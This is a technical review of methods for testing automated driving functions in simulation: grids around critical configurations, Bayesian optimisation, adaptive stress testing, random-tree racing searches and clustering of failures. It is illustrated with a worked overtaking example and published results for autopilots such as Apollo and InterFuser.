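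The same idea applies to the worked example. With an oncoming vehicle at 30 m/s, the critical distance is 440 m at a lead speed of 17.5 m/s and 660 m at 20 m/s. Just below these distances no safe overtake exists and the function should stay behind, but because its threshold is 350 m, it pulls out and collides. Just above them, it overtakes safely. Two runs for each of the five lead speeds, one on either side of the critical distance, are enough to expose the failures at 17.5 and 20 m/s. The runs just above the critical distance would all pass, so on their own they would make the function look safe. They do show that it is too cautious behind slow vehicles, since at a lead speed of 10 m/s it stays behind with 221 m available, although 220 m is enough.

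The researchers regard an overtake as two merges, one into the passing lane and one back, but they tested only a single lane change, with traffic approaching from behind. This division is not enough with oncoming traffic, as Palatti and colleagues noted of earlier methods. If pulling out takes 3 s and the closing speed is 55 m/s, the oncoming vehicle needs to be only 165 m away for the lane change to avoid a collision, but completing the overtake of a lead vehicle driving at 20 m/s needs 660 m. The critical distance for oncoming traffic would therefore have to be based on the whole manoeuvre.

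### Tests of eight autopilots

The 2024 tests covered four autopilots, which are complete open-source driving programs: Apollo, Autoware and the programs built into the simulators CARLA and LGSVL. The tested versions are several years old. Besides lane changes, the tests included merging at a yield sign and two kinds of junction. An autopilot also drove the arriving vehicle.

The researchers started with a coarse grid, varying both distances from 0 to 320 m in steps of 40 m. They then refined it only where the behaviour switched between waiting and going ahead. For Apollo, the finest step was 5 m, and testing its lane changes at four ego speeds took 2,688 runs. A uniform 5 m grid would have 65 × 65 = 4,225 points for each speed, or 16,900 in total.

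Across all four situations, Li and colleagues recorded 3,962 defects in 14,506 runs, or 27%. For the lane changes, the results were:

| Outcome | Apollo | Autoware | CARLA | LGSVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed in lane safely | 1,067 (40%) | 381 (100%) | 371 (31%) | 887 (52%) |
| Changed lane safely | 727 (27%) | 0 | 611 (51%) | 641 (38%) |
| Collision | 15 (0.6%) | 0 | 209 (18%) | 179 (10%) |
| Software failure | 667 (25%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
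| Stopped between lanes | 212 (8%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs | 2,688 | 381 | 1,191 | 1,707 |

The refined grid concentrates runs where the autopilots are most likely to fail, so these percentages are not failure rates. Autoware's clean record is not evidence of skill because Autoware never changed lanes, however much room it had. Apollo's software failures occurred mainly because it could not find a workable plan once it was between the lanes.

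Blame is also harder to assign than the method suggests. In 235 of the 403 collisions, the arriving vehicle ran into the ego. An autopilot drove that vehicle too, so some of these collisions may have happened because the arriving vehicle braked late, not because the ego made a bad decision.

The group then tested four end-to-end autopilots, in which a neural network turns sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering and acceleration. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* that three of them, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, could not change lanes. LMDrive failed to overtake a stationary vehicle even with no other traffic, and it did not change lanes on an empty road when its route required it. InterFuser did change lanes, but 119 of its 730 runs (16%) ended in an accident. All four have top speeds between 4 and 6.5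 m/s, so the tests could not reveal flaws that appear only at higher speeds.

These tests also showed that one run per point, which every grid assumes is enough, can be too few. For the 2024 tests, the researchers had removed the sources of randomness in the autopilots, for example by fixing random seeds. In 2025 they could not do this completely, because CARLA's simulated camera images varied slightly even when the scene was identical, and LMDrive samples its laser data at random. They therefore ran each configuration five times. In one merging test, LMDrive waited three times, merged safely once and hit the arriving vehicle once. Even if all five runs at a point pass, the calculation behind the 3/n rule shows only that the failure probability there is below 45%, with 95% confidence.

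All four end-to-end autopilots had published scores from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking that scores how much of a route a car completes and applies penalties for collisions and traffic violations. In one of the Leaderboard's ten prepared hazards, which is close to the overtake in this report, a vehicle stands in the ego's lane while another approaches in the opposite lane at only 20 km/h. None of the four benchmarks that Li and colleagues examined includes this hazard. InterFuser came first in all four, with 56 to 79 points out of 100, but these scores do not measure overtaking against oncoming traffic.

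### Does passing a hard case imply passing an easier one?

The 2024 results already contain counterexamples. In one row of Apollo's lane-change tests, the ego drove at 10 m/s and the arriving vehicle started 60 m away. Apollo changed lanes safely when the front vehicle was 60 to 70 m ahead. When the front vehicle was 75 m or more ahead, which leaves more room, the arriving vehicle hit the ego. At 15 m/s, Apollo stayed in its lane when the arriving vehicle was 85 to 150 m away. When it was only 60 to 80 m away, Apollo often started to change lanes, and its software failed during the manoeuvre.

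In their comparison of test methods, Li and colleagues sorted the failures of all eight autopilots. Most are transition failures, in which an autopilot that should switch from waiting to going ahead goes too early. The 350 m threshold in the worked example produces this kind of failure. Others contradict the assumption of rationality, because the autopilot passed a hard case but failed one with at least as much room in every respect. Apollo and all four end-to-end systems had such failures, which made up 3.9% of Apollo's lane-change tests and 3.8% of InterFuser's. Across the four situations, the highest share was 7.3%, for MILE at traffic lights.

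Only two of the eight autopilots therefore broke the assumption in lane changes, but four of the others hardly tested it. Autoware, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive never changed lanes, so they could not have passed a lane change and failed an easier one. Only CARLA's and LGSVL's programs changed lanes without breaking the assumption.

Some apparent violations may arise because the other vehicle reacts to the ego. When Apollo merged at 15 m/s, it went ahead safely with the arriving vehicle 65 to 85 m away, waited at most distances from 90 to 155 m, and went ahead again from 160 m. The researchers count this as irrational caution, but they trace much of it to the arriving vehicle, which stopped to let the ego go when starting close by and steered around the ego when it had more time. The argument about easier cases depends on other vehicles not reacting in this way. If they do, a greater starting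 distance does not always make the test easier.

Critical configurations are still useful because they find failures with few runs, and a failure counts however the autopilot performs elsewhere. But a few passed tests at the edge of the easier region do not show that the region is safe. Engineers can check that assumption with random runs inside the region. If failures made up 3.9% of it, 76 random runs would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Detecting much smaller shares would again require the large numbers of runs described in the previous section.

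### From tested points to the space between them

A grid also relies on the assumption that a car which passes from one starting point would pass from any later point along its path. Li and colleagues call this property determinacy and found that seven of the eight autopilots lack it even for braking. Apollo, for example, needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, and it covers the last 20.4 m after slowing to 15 m/s. When a test starts at 15 m/s, however, Apollo needs 31.7 m. It would therefore fail a test that starts at 15 m/s with an obstacle 25 m ahead, although it can stop from 15 m/s within that distance when it has been braking from 20 m/s.

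This happens because Apollo builds up its braking force gradually. When it reaches 15 m/s, it is already braking hard in the first test but has not started braking in the second. The speed is the same but the deceleration differs, so the result looks more like a missing parameter than a fault in the autopilot. Adding the current deceleration to the scenario space would separate the two cases, but it would also add a dimension.

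CARLA's autopilot has the same problem while accelerating, with worse consequences. At a junction, it started at 5 m/s and crossed safely ahead of an arriving vehicle. The researchers then started a new test from a point on that path, where the car was driving at 6.3 m/s and the arriving vehicle was 20.75 m away. This time the car accelerated less and collided.

If behaviour is regular enough, engineers can prove something about the points they did not simulate. Suppose a vehicle that starts faster always reaches the conflict point sooner and at a higher speed. Of two starting speeds, the vehicle needs a larger gap to the arriving vehicle at the slower one and a longer braking distance to the front vehicle at the faster one. If the available distances meet both requirements, a safe way of going ahead exists for every starting speed in between. The proof covers only what the vehicle can do,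 so concluding that the autopilot also passes again requires assuming rationality.

In the worked example, the function is simple enough for the full conclusion. With a lead speed of 15.5 m/s, an oncoming speed of 30 m/s and a distance D of 350 m, the overtake needs 347 m and passes. Lowering either speed reduces the distance needed, and raising D only adds room. That single run therefore proves the function safe at all lead speeds up to 15.5 m/s, which is 55% of the scenario space. If the developers raised the threshold to 415 m and kept the limit of 17 m/s, one run at 17 m/s, 30 m/s and 415 m would cover the rest. Both conclusions depend on the model's formula and on the function applying its threshold exactly.

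For a function without such a formula, engineers can use a bound on how quickly the outcome changes. Near a lead speed of 20 m/s, with an oncoming vehicle at 25 m/s, the distance needed rises by at most 120 m for each extra 1 m/s. A run with 60 m to spare therefore covers the next 0.5 m/s of lead speed below 20 m/s. Runs must be closer together where the margin is smaller or the outcome changes faster. Where the behaviour jumps, no finite bound exists, so no spacing is close enough. Apollo's row of lane changes switched from collision to success and back within 5 m, which suggests that such jumps may be common in practice.

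Li and colleagues conclude that no existing test method can give strong enough guarantees for autopilots like these, and that developers should design for rationality and determinacy from the start. They think this is possible with conventional software, where engineers write the rules for accelerating and braking, but find it hard to imagine for end-to-end neural networks.

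## Search directed at failures

A grid normally fixes every run in advance, but Li and colleagues refined theirs only where an autopilot's behaviour switched. A directed search goes further and uses each result to choose the next run. This can save many simulations, but the failures it finds no longer show how much of the scenario space fails.

### Criticality scores

If every run passes, pass/fail results can't guide a search towards failures. Engineers therefore use a criticality score, a number that rises as a run comes closer to failing. *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) defines the score as the negative of the smallest distance between two vehicles during the run or, if they collide, half the collision speed. A run with a smallest distance of 2 m scores −2, and a crash at 10 m/s scores +5.

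For overtaking against oncoming traffic, the smallest distance is a poor score. In every run without a collision, the ego and the oncoming vehicle pass each other in neighbouring lanes, perhaps 3.5 m apart, so the score is about the same whether the ego returned to its lane with 300 m to spare, with 10 m to spare, or never pulled out. A more useful score is the distance left between the two vehicles when the ego is back in its lane. In the worked example, this is D minus the distance the manoeuvre needs.

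More generally, a score can measure how far a run is from breaking the pass criterion. *Specification-Guided Critical Scenario Identification for Automated Driving* (Molin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2023) uses signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, to express the criterion. A monitoring program calculates the margin by which a run satisfies or breaks the criterion.

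### One round of Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation looks for the highest-scoring scenario in few simulation runs. It fits a surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. The model gives a predicted score for every untested scenario and a standard deviation for that prediction. A rule called an acquisition function uses both to choose the next scenario to run.

In the worked example, the oncoming vehicle drives at 30 m/s and starts 350 m away, and only the lead speed varies. The score is the shortfall, which is the distance needed minus the 350 m available. A positive shortfall means a collision. Two runs have passed, with shortfalls of −130 m at a lead speed of 10 m/s and −50 m at 14 m/s.

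The Gaussian process assumes that scenarios with similar lead speeds have similar scores. Here, the assumed correlation between the scores at two speeds d m/s apart is exp(−d²/18), and before any run, every score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 m. (In practice, the software fits such settings to the data.) Let y be the vector of known scores, K the matrix of their covariances, and k the vector of covariances between a new scenario's score and the known scores. The predicted score is then kᵀK⁻¹y, with a variance of 100² − kᵀK⁻¹k.

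| Lead speed | Prediction after two runs | Chance of beating −50 m | Prediction after a third run at 19 m/s | True shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s | −102 ± 30 m | 4% | −120 m | −96 m |
| 15 m/s | −29 ± 29 m | 77% | +6 m | −20 m |
| 17 m/s | −6 ± 77 m | 72% | +130 m | +63 m |
| 20 m/s | 0 ± 99 m | 69% | +196 m | +310 m |

One acquisition function, probability of improvement, selects the scenario with the best chance of beating the highest score so far. Of the four speeds in the table, that is 15 m/s. If any speed were allowed, it would select one just above 14 m/s, and simulating that speed would add very little information.

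Thompson sampling draws a random curve that fits the model's predictions and their uncertainty, and runs the scenario where this curve peaks. The peak is often at high lead speeds, where the predictions are least certain. Suppose it is at 19 m/s. The overtake then needs 550 m, so the shortfall is 200 m and the run ends in a collision. Refitting the model with this result completes the round. After three simulations, the model predicts that failures begin just below 15 m/s, while the true value is 15.6 m/s.

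The example is easy for the method because the shortfall changes smoothly with the lead speed. If the distance also varied, the score would jump at the function's 350 m threshold, and a smooth model would fit that jump poorly.

### Guided search compared with grids and evenly spread samples

*Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (Awasthi, Imran and colleagues, 2025) tests a motion planner that overtakes or follows a slower vehicle on a straight two-lane highway with no oncoming traffic. The planner treats its distance from the other vehicle as a hard constraint, so no run ends in a collision. Runs fail when the car leaves the road or the planner finds no valid plan at the start.

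The baseline was a full grid over both speeds and the starting distance. Of its 1,331 runs, 108 failed. The guided search began with 15 spread-out runs and stopped when it had found one failure of each kind, typically after fewer than 100 runs in total. With the car's sideways displacement as the score, the probability of improvement acquisition function missed one kind of failure in five of ten repeats, while Thompson sampling found both.

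Awasthi and colleagues conclude that the search needs far fewer runs than the grid, but the grid found all 108 failing points, while the search stopped after finding one of each kind. Each kind makes up about 4% of the grid, so random draws from the grid would find both after about 37 runs on average. When the researchers added wind, road friction and the car's position in its lane, about a third of the 19,800 grid runs failed. Random draws would then need about 28 runs on average, fewer than the 30 the search used to get started. One search that used only sideways displacement as its score took 472 runs, though alternating between two scores made the search more reliable. The study shows that Bayesian optimisation can find failures in an overtaking planner, but not that it finds them faster than random simulation.

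Molin and colleagues chose a more demanding baseline, a Halton sequence, which spreads points evenly without forming a grid. They tested a simple emergency braking function in CARLA, with the ego vehicle following a car that brakes abruptly. They varied the ego's speed and the distance at which the function starts to brake. In 70 scenarios each, the guided search found 11 that broke a safe-distance rule, and the Halton sequence found 2. The guided search found most of the additional failures by concentrating on high speeds and short braking distances, where an engineer would probably have looked anyway. The Halton sequence's failure rate, about 3%, is a better estimate of how common failures are in this space than the guided search's 16%.

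### Adaptive stress testing

These searches vary a few numbers that stay fixed during a run. In real traffic, an oncoming driver can speed up or slow down at any moment, and sensor errors change constantly. Setting a new acceleration every tenth of a second for ten seconds adds 100 parameters, which is too many for an ordinary grid.

Adaptive stress testing treats the run as a series of decisions. At each time step, a learning agent chooses a disturbance, such as another road user's acceleration or an error in a measured position. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries many disturbances and favours those that earn a higher reward. The reward is designed to lead it to likely failures. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted the method from tests of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Their reward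 has three cases:

- −log(1 + M) for each time step before the run ends, where M measures how unusual the disturbance is.
- 0 if there is a collision.
- −10,000 − 1,000 × the distance to the nearest pedestrian, in metres, if the run ends without one.

The large penalty makes the agent look for a collision first, and the distance term indicates when it is getting closer. The small penalties then favour collisions that need only ordinary behaviour and small sensor errors.

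Koren and colleagues tested a car approaching a crosswalk, with one or two pedestrians whose movements the agent controlled. Their baseline was a tree search, which had found failures in the aircraft tests. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning found more probable collisions than the tree search did, and it needed 0.8 million to 1 million simulator steps rather than 1.9 million to 1.6 billion. In two of the three set-ups, the pedestrian was to blame. The third exposed a flaw in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped onto the road.

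For an overtake, the agent could control the oncoming vehicle's acceleration and the error in the ego's estimate of its distance.

### A commercial truck planner

Most published tests of these methods use simple driving programs that fail easily. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied them to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulated manoeuvre, a cut-in, another vehicle moves into the truck's lane on a highway. The disturbance is an error in where the truck perceives that vehicle to be. Errors along the road have a standard deviation of 1 m plus 2% of the distance, which the researchers regard as an upper limit for an acceptable sensor.

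One study compared random errors with adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling. The last method trains a diffusion model, a type of neural network that generates new examples resembling its training data. The model generates sequences of errors, the simulator runs them, and the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together become the next training data.

| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Collisions in test runs |
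|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | none | 2,000 | 0 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | about 284 (94.6%) |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 9 (3%) |

None of the 2,000 random runs ended in a collision, which by the 3/n rule puts the failure probability below about 0.15% for this scenario and these errors. Both guided methods found collisions in fewer runs, even counting those used for training. A standard car-following model crashed in 40.1% of random runs, so beating random testing on such a model would have been much weaker evidence for the guided methods.

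Adaptive stress testing reached 94.6% mostly by finding one kind of failure repeatedly. Its error sequences were also far less likely than those from the diffusion model, with an average log-probability of −2,870 against −1,491. How likely the failures are depends on the weights in the reward. In a 300-run trial, lowering the penalty for a run without a collision from 10,000 to 500 reduced the share of runs ending in a collision from 96% to 45%, but made the error sequences more likely.

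To see what the failures had in common, Warner and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which describes each error sequence as a mixture of a few recurring patterns, to 300 failing runs from adaptive stress testing. They grouped the patterns and reconstructed three typical error sequences, which caused collisions in every scenario where they were replayed. Errors along the road had more influence than sideways errors. However, the first three components explained only 40% of the variation, and some of the patterns they captured came from the search itself. The agent had to shift the other vehicle's perceived position to the left to cause a collision, but it needlessly shifted it to the right first.

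Reinforcement learning sometimes finds fewer failures than other search methods. In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) used it to train an adversarial vehicle to make others crash without crashing itself. They compared it with cross-entropy sampling, which shifts its distribution towards the most critical runs, as Jesenski's search did. In 1,000 samples on a multi-lane highway, reinforcement learning found about 155 failures and cross-entropy sampling found 118. In a single-lane platoon, reinforcement learning found 104 and cross-entropy sampling 528. Reinforcement learning also took about three times as long per simulation on the highway, so even there it found fewer failures per hour of computing.

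### Racing overtakes and random trees

The most detailed search for overtaking failures comes from motor racing. Bak, Betz and colleagues (2021), in *Stress Testing Autonomous Racing Overtake Maneuvers with RRT*, tested five path planners in a simulator for F1TENTH, a competition for small autonomous race cars. Two cars using the same planner start at fixed positions, with the opponent ahead. The tester changes only the opponent's speed command, lowering or raising it by 20% for one second at a time. Over 20 seconds, these choices allow more than a million different races.

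Random testing starts every race from the beginning and picks one of the two changes each second, until the ego crashes or completes a lap. Many of these races end in a crash at the first bends. In the rest, the cars are often far apart by the second half of the track, so few overtakes happen there.

Bak and colleagues instead used a rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), a method from robot path planning. Each node of the tree is a saved state of the simulation, which the program can resume without repeating the race up to that point. The search describes each state by two numbers, the ego's progress around the track and the opponent's lead over it, both as percentages of the track length. It then repeats four steps:

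1. Pick a random target with progress between 0% and 95% and a lead between −5% and 5%.
2. Find the saved state closest to this target.
3. Simulate one more second from there with a slower opponent, and another with a faster one.
4. Save both new states in the tree.

The limits on the lead restrict the search to situations where the cars are close enough to overtake, and the random targets spread it along the whole track.

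Each method had 2,000 seconds of simulated time per planner, and the researchers repeated the comparison ten times. They counted any collision with the opponent or the track boundary as a failure. To avoid counting similar crashes repeatedly, they grouped those at nearly the same place and counted each group, and each isolated crash, as one unique crash. The averages were:

| Planner | Crashes, random → tree | Crashes in second half of track | Unique crashes |
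|---|---|---|---|
| Lane Switcher | 83.4 → 254.0 | 5.2 → 15.2 | 27.9 → 30.7 |
| Gap Follower | 65.6 → 176.8 | 13.4 → 84.3 | 26.4 → 46.9 |
| Disparity Extender | 73.4 → 342.5 | 4.4 → 85.6 | 12.4 → 26.8 |
| Frenet Planner | 201.4 → 423.3 | 2.0 → 219.1 | 23.3 → 69.3 |
| Graph Planner | 23.8 → 33.5 | 1.2 → 3.2 | 4.5 → 6.2 |

The tree found more crashes than random races did for every planner, including the Disparity Extender, which won the 2019 F1TENTH race. The largest ratio, 109.6 times as many crashes in the second half of the track for the Frenet Planner, is due more to the baseline than to the tree, because random races seldom got that far with the cars close together. Starting random races at different points on the track would have been a fairer test. Unique crashes are the better measure, and the tree found between 1.1 and 3 times as many of them. For the Lane Switcher, it found about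 170 more crashes but only three more unique ones.

"Unique" refers only to location, so the same mistake at two bends counts twice, and two different mistakes at one bend may count once. The table also can't be used to rank the planners by safety, because those that crashed least also completed the fewest overtakes. The results would differ on a public road, because a race has no oncoming traffic.

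Racing teams have since moved to full-size cars. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (Lambertini, Pini and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can run a set of overtaking scenarios whenever a programmer changes the overtaking code. In one scenario, the ego starts at 270 km/h, 100 m behind an opponent driving at 220 km/h, and loses its satellite positioning and optical sensors as the overtake begins. The ego completed the overtake when the remaining position data was also delayed by 100 ms. When the team raised the delay in the laser-based position estimate to 500 ms, the ego hit the opponent and left the track. The team increased the fault severity in steps rather than using a search, and the simulated opponent does not react to a collision.

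Another team crashed a real car during an attack-and-defend run. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (2026) attributes a critical weakness to the software's reliance on a single prediction of the opponent's path, and calls for more automated simulation of varied, interactive racing situations. Bak and colleagues' search did vary the opponent's behaviour, but only its speed.

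### Near-copies, unavoidable crashes and missing failure rates

A search can maximise a score without exploring the whole failure region. In the worked example, the largest shortfall is 310 m, at a lead speed of 20 m/s, an oncoming speed of 30 m/s and a distance of 350 m. A successful search converges on this corner and returns many collisions near it, but engineers would still not know that failures begin at 15.6 m/s.

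Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, argue that using two scores does not solve this. Such a search looks for the best trade-offs, the scenarios in which neither score can get worse for the car without the other getting better. These trade-offs form at most a curve on a plot of the two scores, while the failures fill an area. In tests of an automated parking system and a program that reads handwritten digits, a widely used genetic algorithm covered the failures no better than random testing. Rewarding the algorithm for variety narrowed the gap by 52.1% on average, but it still did not outperform random testing.

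This matters most when failures are common. The researchers defined failure in three ways for the parking system. Random testing was better under the definition that gave the largest failure region, and the two methods were equal under the other two. Random testing found no failures in Warner and colleagues' truck planner, so it covered none of the failure region.

The variety of failures found also depends on which features of the scenarios the search compares. *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* tests this directly at a simulated intersection. When Javanmardi and colleagues required different speeds and entry times, a representative run of their genetic algorithm returned six scenarios but only two types of crash. When they required different angles between the vehicles at the most critical moment, it returned four scenarios, all of different types. The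 ego vehicle followed a fixed path at 5 m/s and never reacted, so these results apply to the search and not to a driving function. The choice of score can also affect variety. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) found that a distance-based score kept leading an older tool, AV-Fuzzer, to the same near-collision pattern, while targeting different traffic conflicts produced more types of collision. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) reports the same problem with another tool, PAFOT, which kept rediscovering nearby failures.

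Guided search does not always reduce variety. In *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation* (2025), 75 highway runs chosen by Bayesian optimisation contained more critical behaviour than 75 evenly spread ones and were about as diverse.

A search that controls the oncoming vehicle can also produce crashes that no driving function could prevent, for example by making that vehicle accelerate hard once the ego vehicle is past its point of no return. Tuncali and Fainekos (2019), in *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore proposed a score that favours near misses and collisions that the ego vehicle could almost have avoided. Molin and colleagues discard runs in which other traffic breaks a stated assumption, such as a limit on how hard the lead vehicle brakes. They still counted one such failure against the ego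 vehicle because it was already too close before the lead vehicle braked too hard.

Warner and colleagues sorted the diffusion model's nine collisions by the braking needed to prevent them. They called four unavoidable because these required more than 7 m/s², which the truck could not reach. But the braking needed rises steeply just before any impact, and on average it passed this limit only 0.23 seconds before the collision. The truck might have avoided some of the four if it had reacted earlier.

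Filtering the crashes still does not give a failure rate. Warner and colleagues aim to sample failures in proportion to their probability under the assumed sensor errors, which would show which failures are more likely but not how often the truck fails overall. Importance sampling can estimate the overall rate, but only if engineers know how likely the search was to choose each run. With Bayesian optimisation, every choice depends on all earlier results, so that probability is usually impractical to calculate. The simplest remedy is to leave the search results out of the estimate and use them only to decide where a new random sample should be denser.

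## Learning failure clusters and parameter regions from simulation results

A search can produce hundreds of failing runs, more than engineers want to watch one by one. Clustering these runs helps engineers see how many different kinds of failure there are. To show where in the scenario space the function fails, a model has to learn from both passing and failing runs.

None of the studies below tests overtaking against oncoming traffic. The worked example, with its original 350 m threshold, shows how their methods would apply to this manoeuvre.

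### Measuring how alike two failures are

The simplest description of a run is its parameters. Take three failing runs from the worked example, all with a lead speed of 20 m/s:

| Run | Oncoming speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 m/s | 360 m |
| B | 30 m/s | 640 m |
| C | 15 m/s | 360 m |

The way engineers scale the parameters can affect which failures they group together. Run A differs from run B by 280 m and from run C by 15 m/s. If engineers use the raw numbers, C is much closer to A than B is, because 15 is less than 280. If they divide each parameter by its range, the differences become 0.4 and 1, and B is closer.

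Parameters also don't describe what happens during a run. Apollo's lane changes switched from collision to success and back within 5 m, so runs with almost the same parameters can unfold very differently. Many studies therefore compare how positions, speeds or criticality scores change over time.

*Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Schütt, Otten and Sax, 2023) clusters simulation runs of a car turning at an intersection. It compares runs using dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses the time axis until two curves match as well as possible. Two runs in which the car brakes in the same way, but one second apart, therefore count as similar. The DBSCAN algorithm then groups runs that lie densely together, without needing the number of groups in advance. In one scenario, the researchers reduced about 400 runs to 32 representatives, with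 15 from the edge of each of two clusters and one from each centre.

Comparing every pair of runs took about three hours for 300 runs and would take 15 days for 3,375, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of runs. Three years earlier, in *Clustering of the Scenario Space for the Assessment of Automated Driving*, Kerber, Wagner and colleagues had used their own distance measure to cluster ordinary lane changes, rather than failures, from the highD motorway recordings. They aimed to describe the traffic that a test programme should cover.

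### Dynasto: from 200 failures to 12 patterns

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete recent example. It tests an ego vehicle on a two-lane highway in a simple two-dimensional simulator, with one other vehicle going the same way. It finds failures by training the other vehicle to provoke collisions and then varying the starting conditions.

Before clustering, it discards collisions that it attributes to the other vehicle. A collision is invalid if the other vehicle cut in or braked too close in front of the ego, or accelerated behind it in the same lane. For vehicles in the same lane, "too close" means less than

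(v_f² − v_l²)/10 + 0.2 × v_f + 5 metres,

where v_f is the speed of the following vehicle and v_l that of the leading one. The formula assumes that both can brake at 5 m/s² and that the follower reacts within 0.2 s. If both drive at 25 m/s, the required distance is only 10 m, or 0.4 s of driving. With a reaction time of 1 s, it would be 30 m. Some of Dynasto's valid failures may therefore be crashes that a human driver could not have avoided either.

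Dynasto then removes near-duplicate failures and turns each remaining one into a sequence of events, with one entry per time step. A typical sequence has three uneventful steps, a cut-in by the other vehicle, two more uneventful steps, two steps of braking and a collision. The distance between two sequences is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. Dynasto links each failure to its nearest neighbours in a graph, and the Leiden algorithm divides this graph into groups with many internal links and few links between groups. The researchers tuned the procedure on about 100 failures that they had sorted by hand into seven groups.

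Humeniuk and colleagues grouped roughly 200 failures into about 12 clusters for each of the two driving programs tested, then watched representative recordings. In some, the ego vehicle changed lanes into a vehicle beside it. In others, it failed to brake for a slowing vehicle, or it cut in so closely ahead of the other vehicle that it was hit from behind. Only one of the programs moved aside to avoid the other vehicle and then changed lanes into it.

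The event sequences are easy to read, but the edit distance between them also depends on timing. Delaying the whole typical sequence by three steps takes three edits, while removing the cut-in takes only one, even though the result is a different kind of failure, in which a vehicle already ahead brakes. Tuning the distance on hand-sorted examples can reduce this problem, but only for failures like those in the examples.

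Clusters, like the unique crashes in the racing study, are also useful for comparing searches. Dynasto's genetic algorithm found more individual failures than random variation of the starting conditions. It also found about 10% more clusters, but that difference was not statistically significant.

### Why a cluster need not be a cause

Runs in a cluster look alike under the chosen description, but they can do so for different reasons. In the second scenario tested by Schütt and colleagues, one cluster held all the crashes between the ego and another car, including some caused by the ego and some by the other car. The simulation stopped at impact, so all the crashes had similarly shortened paths.

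Clustering can also split failures that share a cause. All failures in the worked example have the same cause, a threshold that ignores the lead vehicle's speed, and they form one connected region. An algorithm such as k-means, which always returns the number of clusters the user specifies, would still divide this region into three if that number were three.

Inspecting only one run per cluster is risky because runs in the same cluster can fail for different reasons. If a fifth of them fail for a second reason, engineers who inspect one randomly chosen run will miss it 80% of the time. They would have to inspect 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

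To test whether a factor matters for a failure, engineers can change it and rerun the scenario. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes ROCAS, a tool that does this repeatedly, changing both physical parameters and the software. Warner and colleagues ran a similar test by replaying the three typical error sequences for the truck planner. The most influential parts of the error patterns came just before the collision, so engineers know which moments to examine.

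Even a successful re-run does not identify the flaw. Suppose an overtake fails with a lead speed of 20 m/s, an oncoming speed of 30 m/s and a distance of 500 m. It would pass if either the lead speed or the oncoming speed dropped to 15 m/s, or if the distance rose to 700 m. All three parameters affect the outcome, but the flaw is in the function, which still has to be examined. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) accordingly treats tracing a failed scenario back to the software modules that contributed to it as a separate task.

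### Marking out a region with one parameter

If only one parameter varies, a failure region is an interval, so engineers only need to find its ends. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) do this for driving programs in CARLA by varying one factor at a time, such as the width of a gap between parked cars or the time gap in oncoming traffic at a left turn. They estimate the probability that the program goes ahead and, separately, the probability that it gets through without contact. They use a logistic curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, to find where each probability crosses one half, and repeated runs to give a range of uncertainty for that point.

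In the worked example, with a lead speed of 20 m/s and an oncoming speed of 25 m/s, the function attempts to overtake from 350 m but succeeds only from 600 m, so the failure region lies between these distances. Similarly, the learned driving programs in CARLA rarely waited for a gap in oncoming traffic, even those that reliably stopped in front of a blocked corridor.

### Splitting the space with a decision tree

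With several parameters, a decision tree is the easiest model to read. It divides the scenario space in two by comparing one parameter with a threshold, then divides each part again. At each step, the learning program tries every parameter and threshold and keeps the split that best separates failing from passing runs. The Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a part is, equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs in that part that fail. It is zero if all runs pass or all fail. The best split gives the lowest average impurity, weighted by the number of runs in each part.

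For the worked example with a very large number of uniformly drawn runs, the best first split is at a lead speed of about 18.3 m/s. Above it 20% of runs fail, and below it 1.1%. Among the fast lead vehicles, the next split is at a distance of 350 m and the one after that at about 500 m. If engineers allow no more than three splits in a row, the tree looks like this:

| Lead speed | Distance | Share of the space | Runs that fail |
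|---|---|---|---|
| up to 18.3 m/s | any | 83.0% | 1.1% |
| above 18.3 m/s | below 350 m | 6.1% | 0% |
| above 18.3 m/s | 350 to 500 m | 3.6% | 80% |
| above 18.3 m/s | 500 m or more | 7.3% | 6.9% |

(The tree also splits the slow lead vehicles further, but no part there fails in more than half of its runs, so the table combines them.)

The third row is a condition that is easy to read. It predicts a failure if the lead vehicle is faster than 18.3 m/s and the oncoming vehicle is between 350 and 500 m away. Engineers can use it as a first draft of a guard rule. Failures start at 15.6 m/s, but they are rare just above that speed, so the tree's threshold is higher. The condition also leaves out the oncoming vehicle's speed, which affects the outcome.

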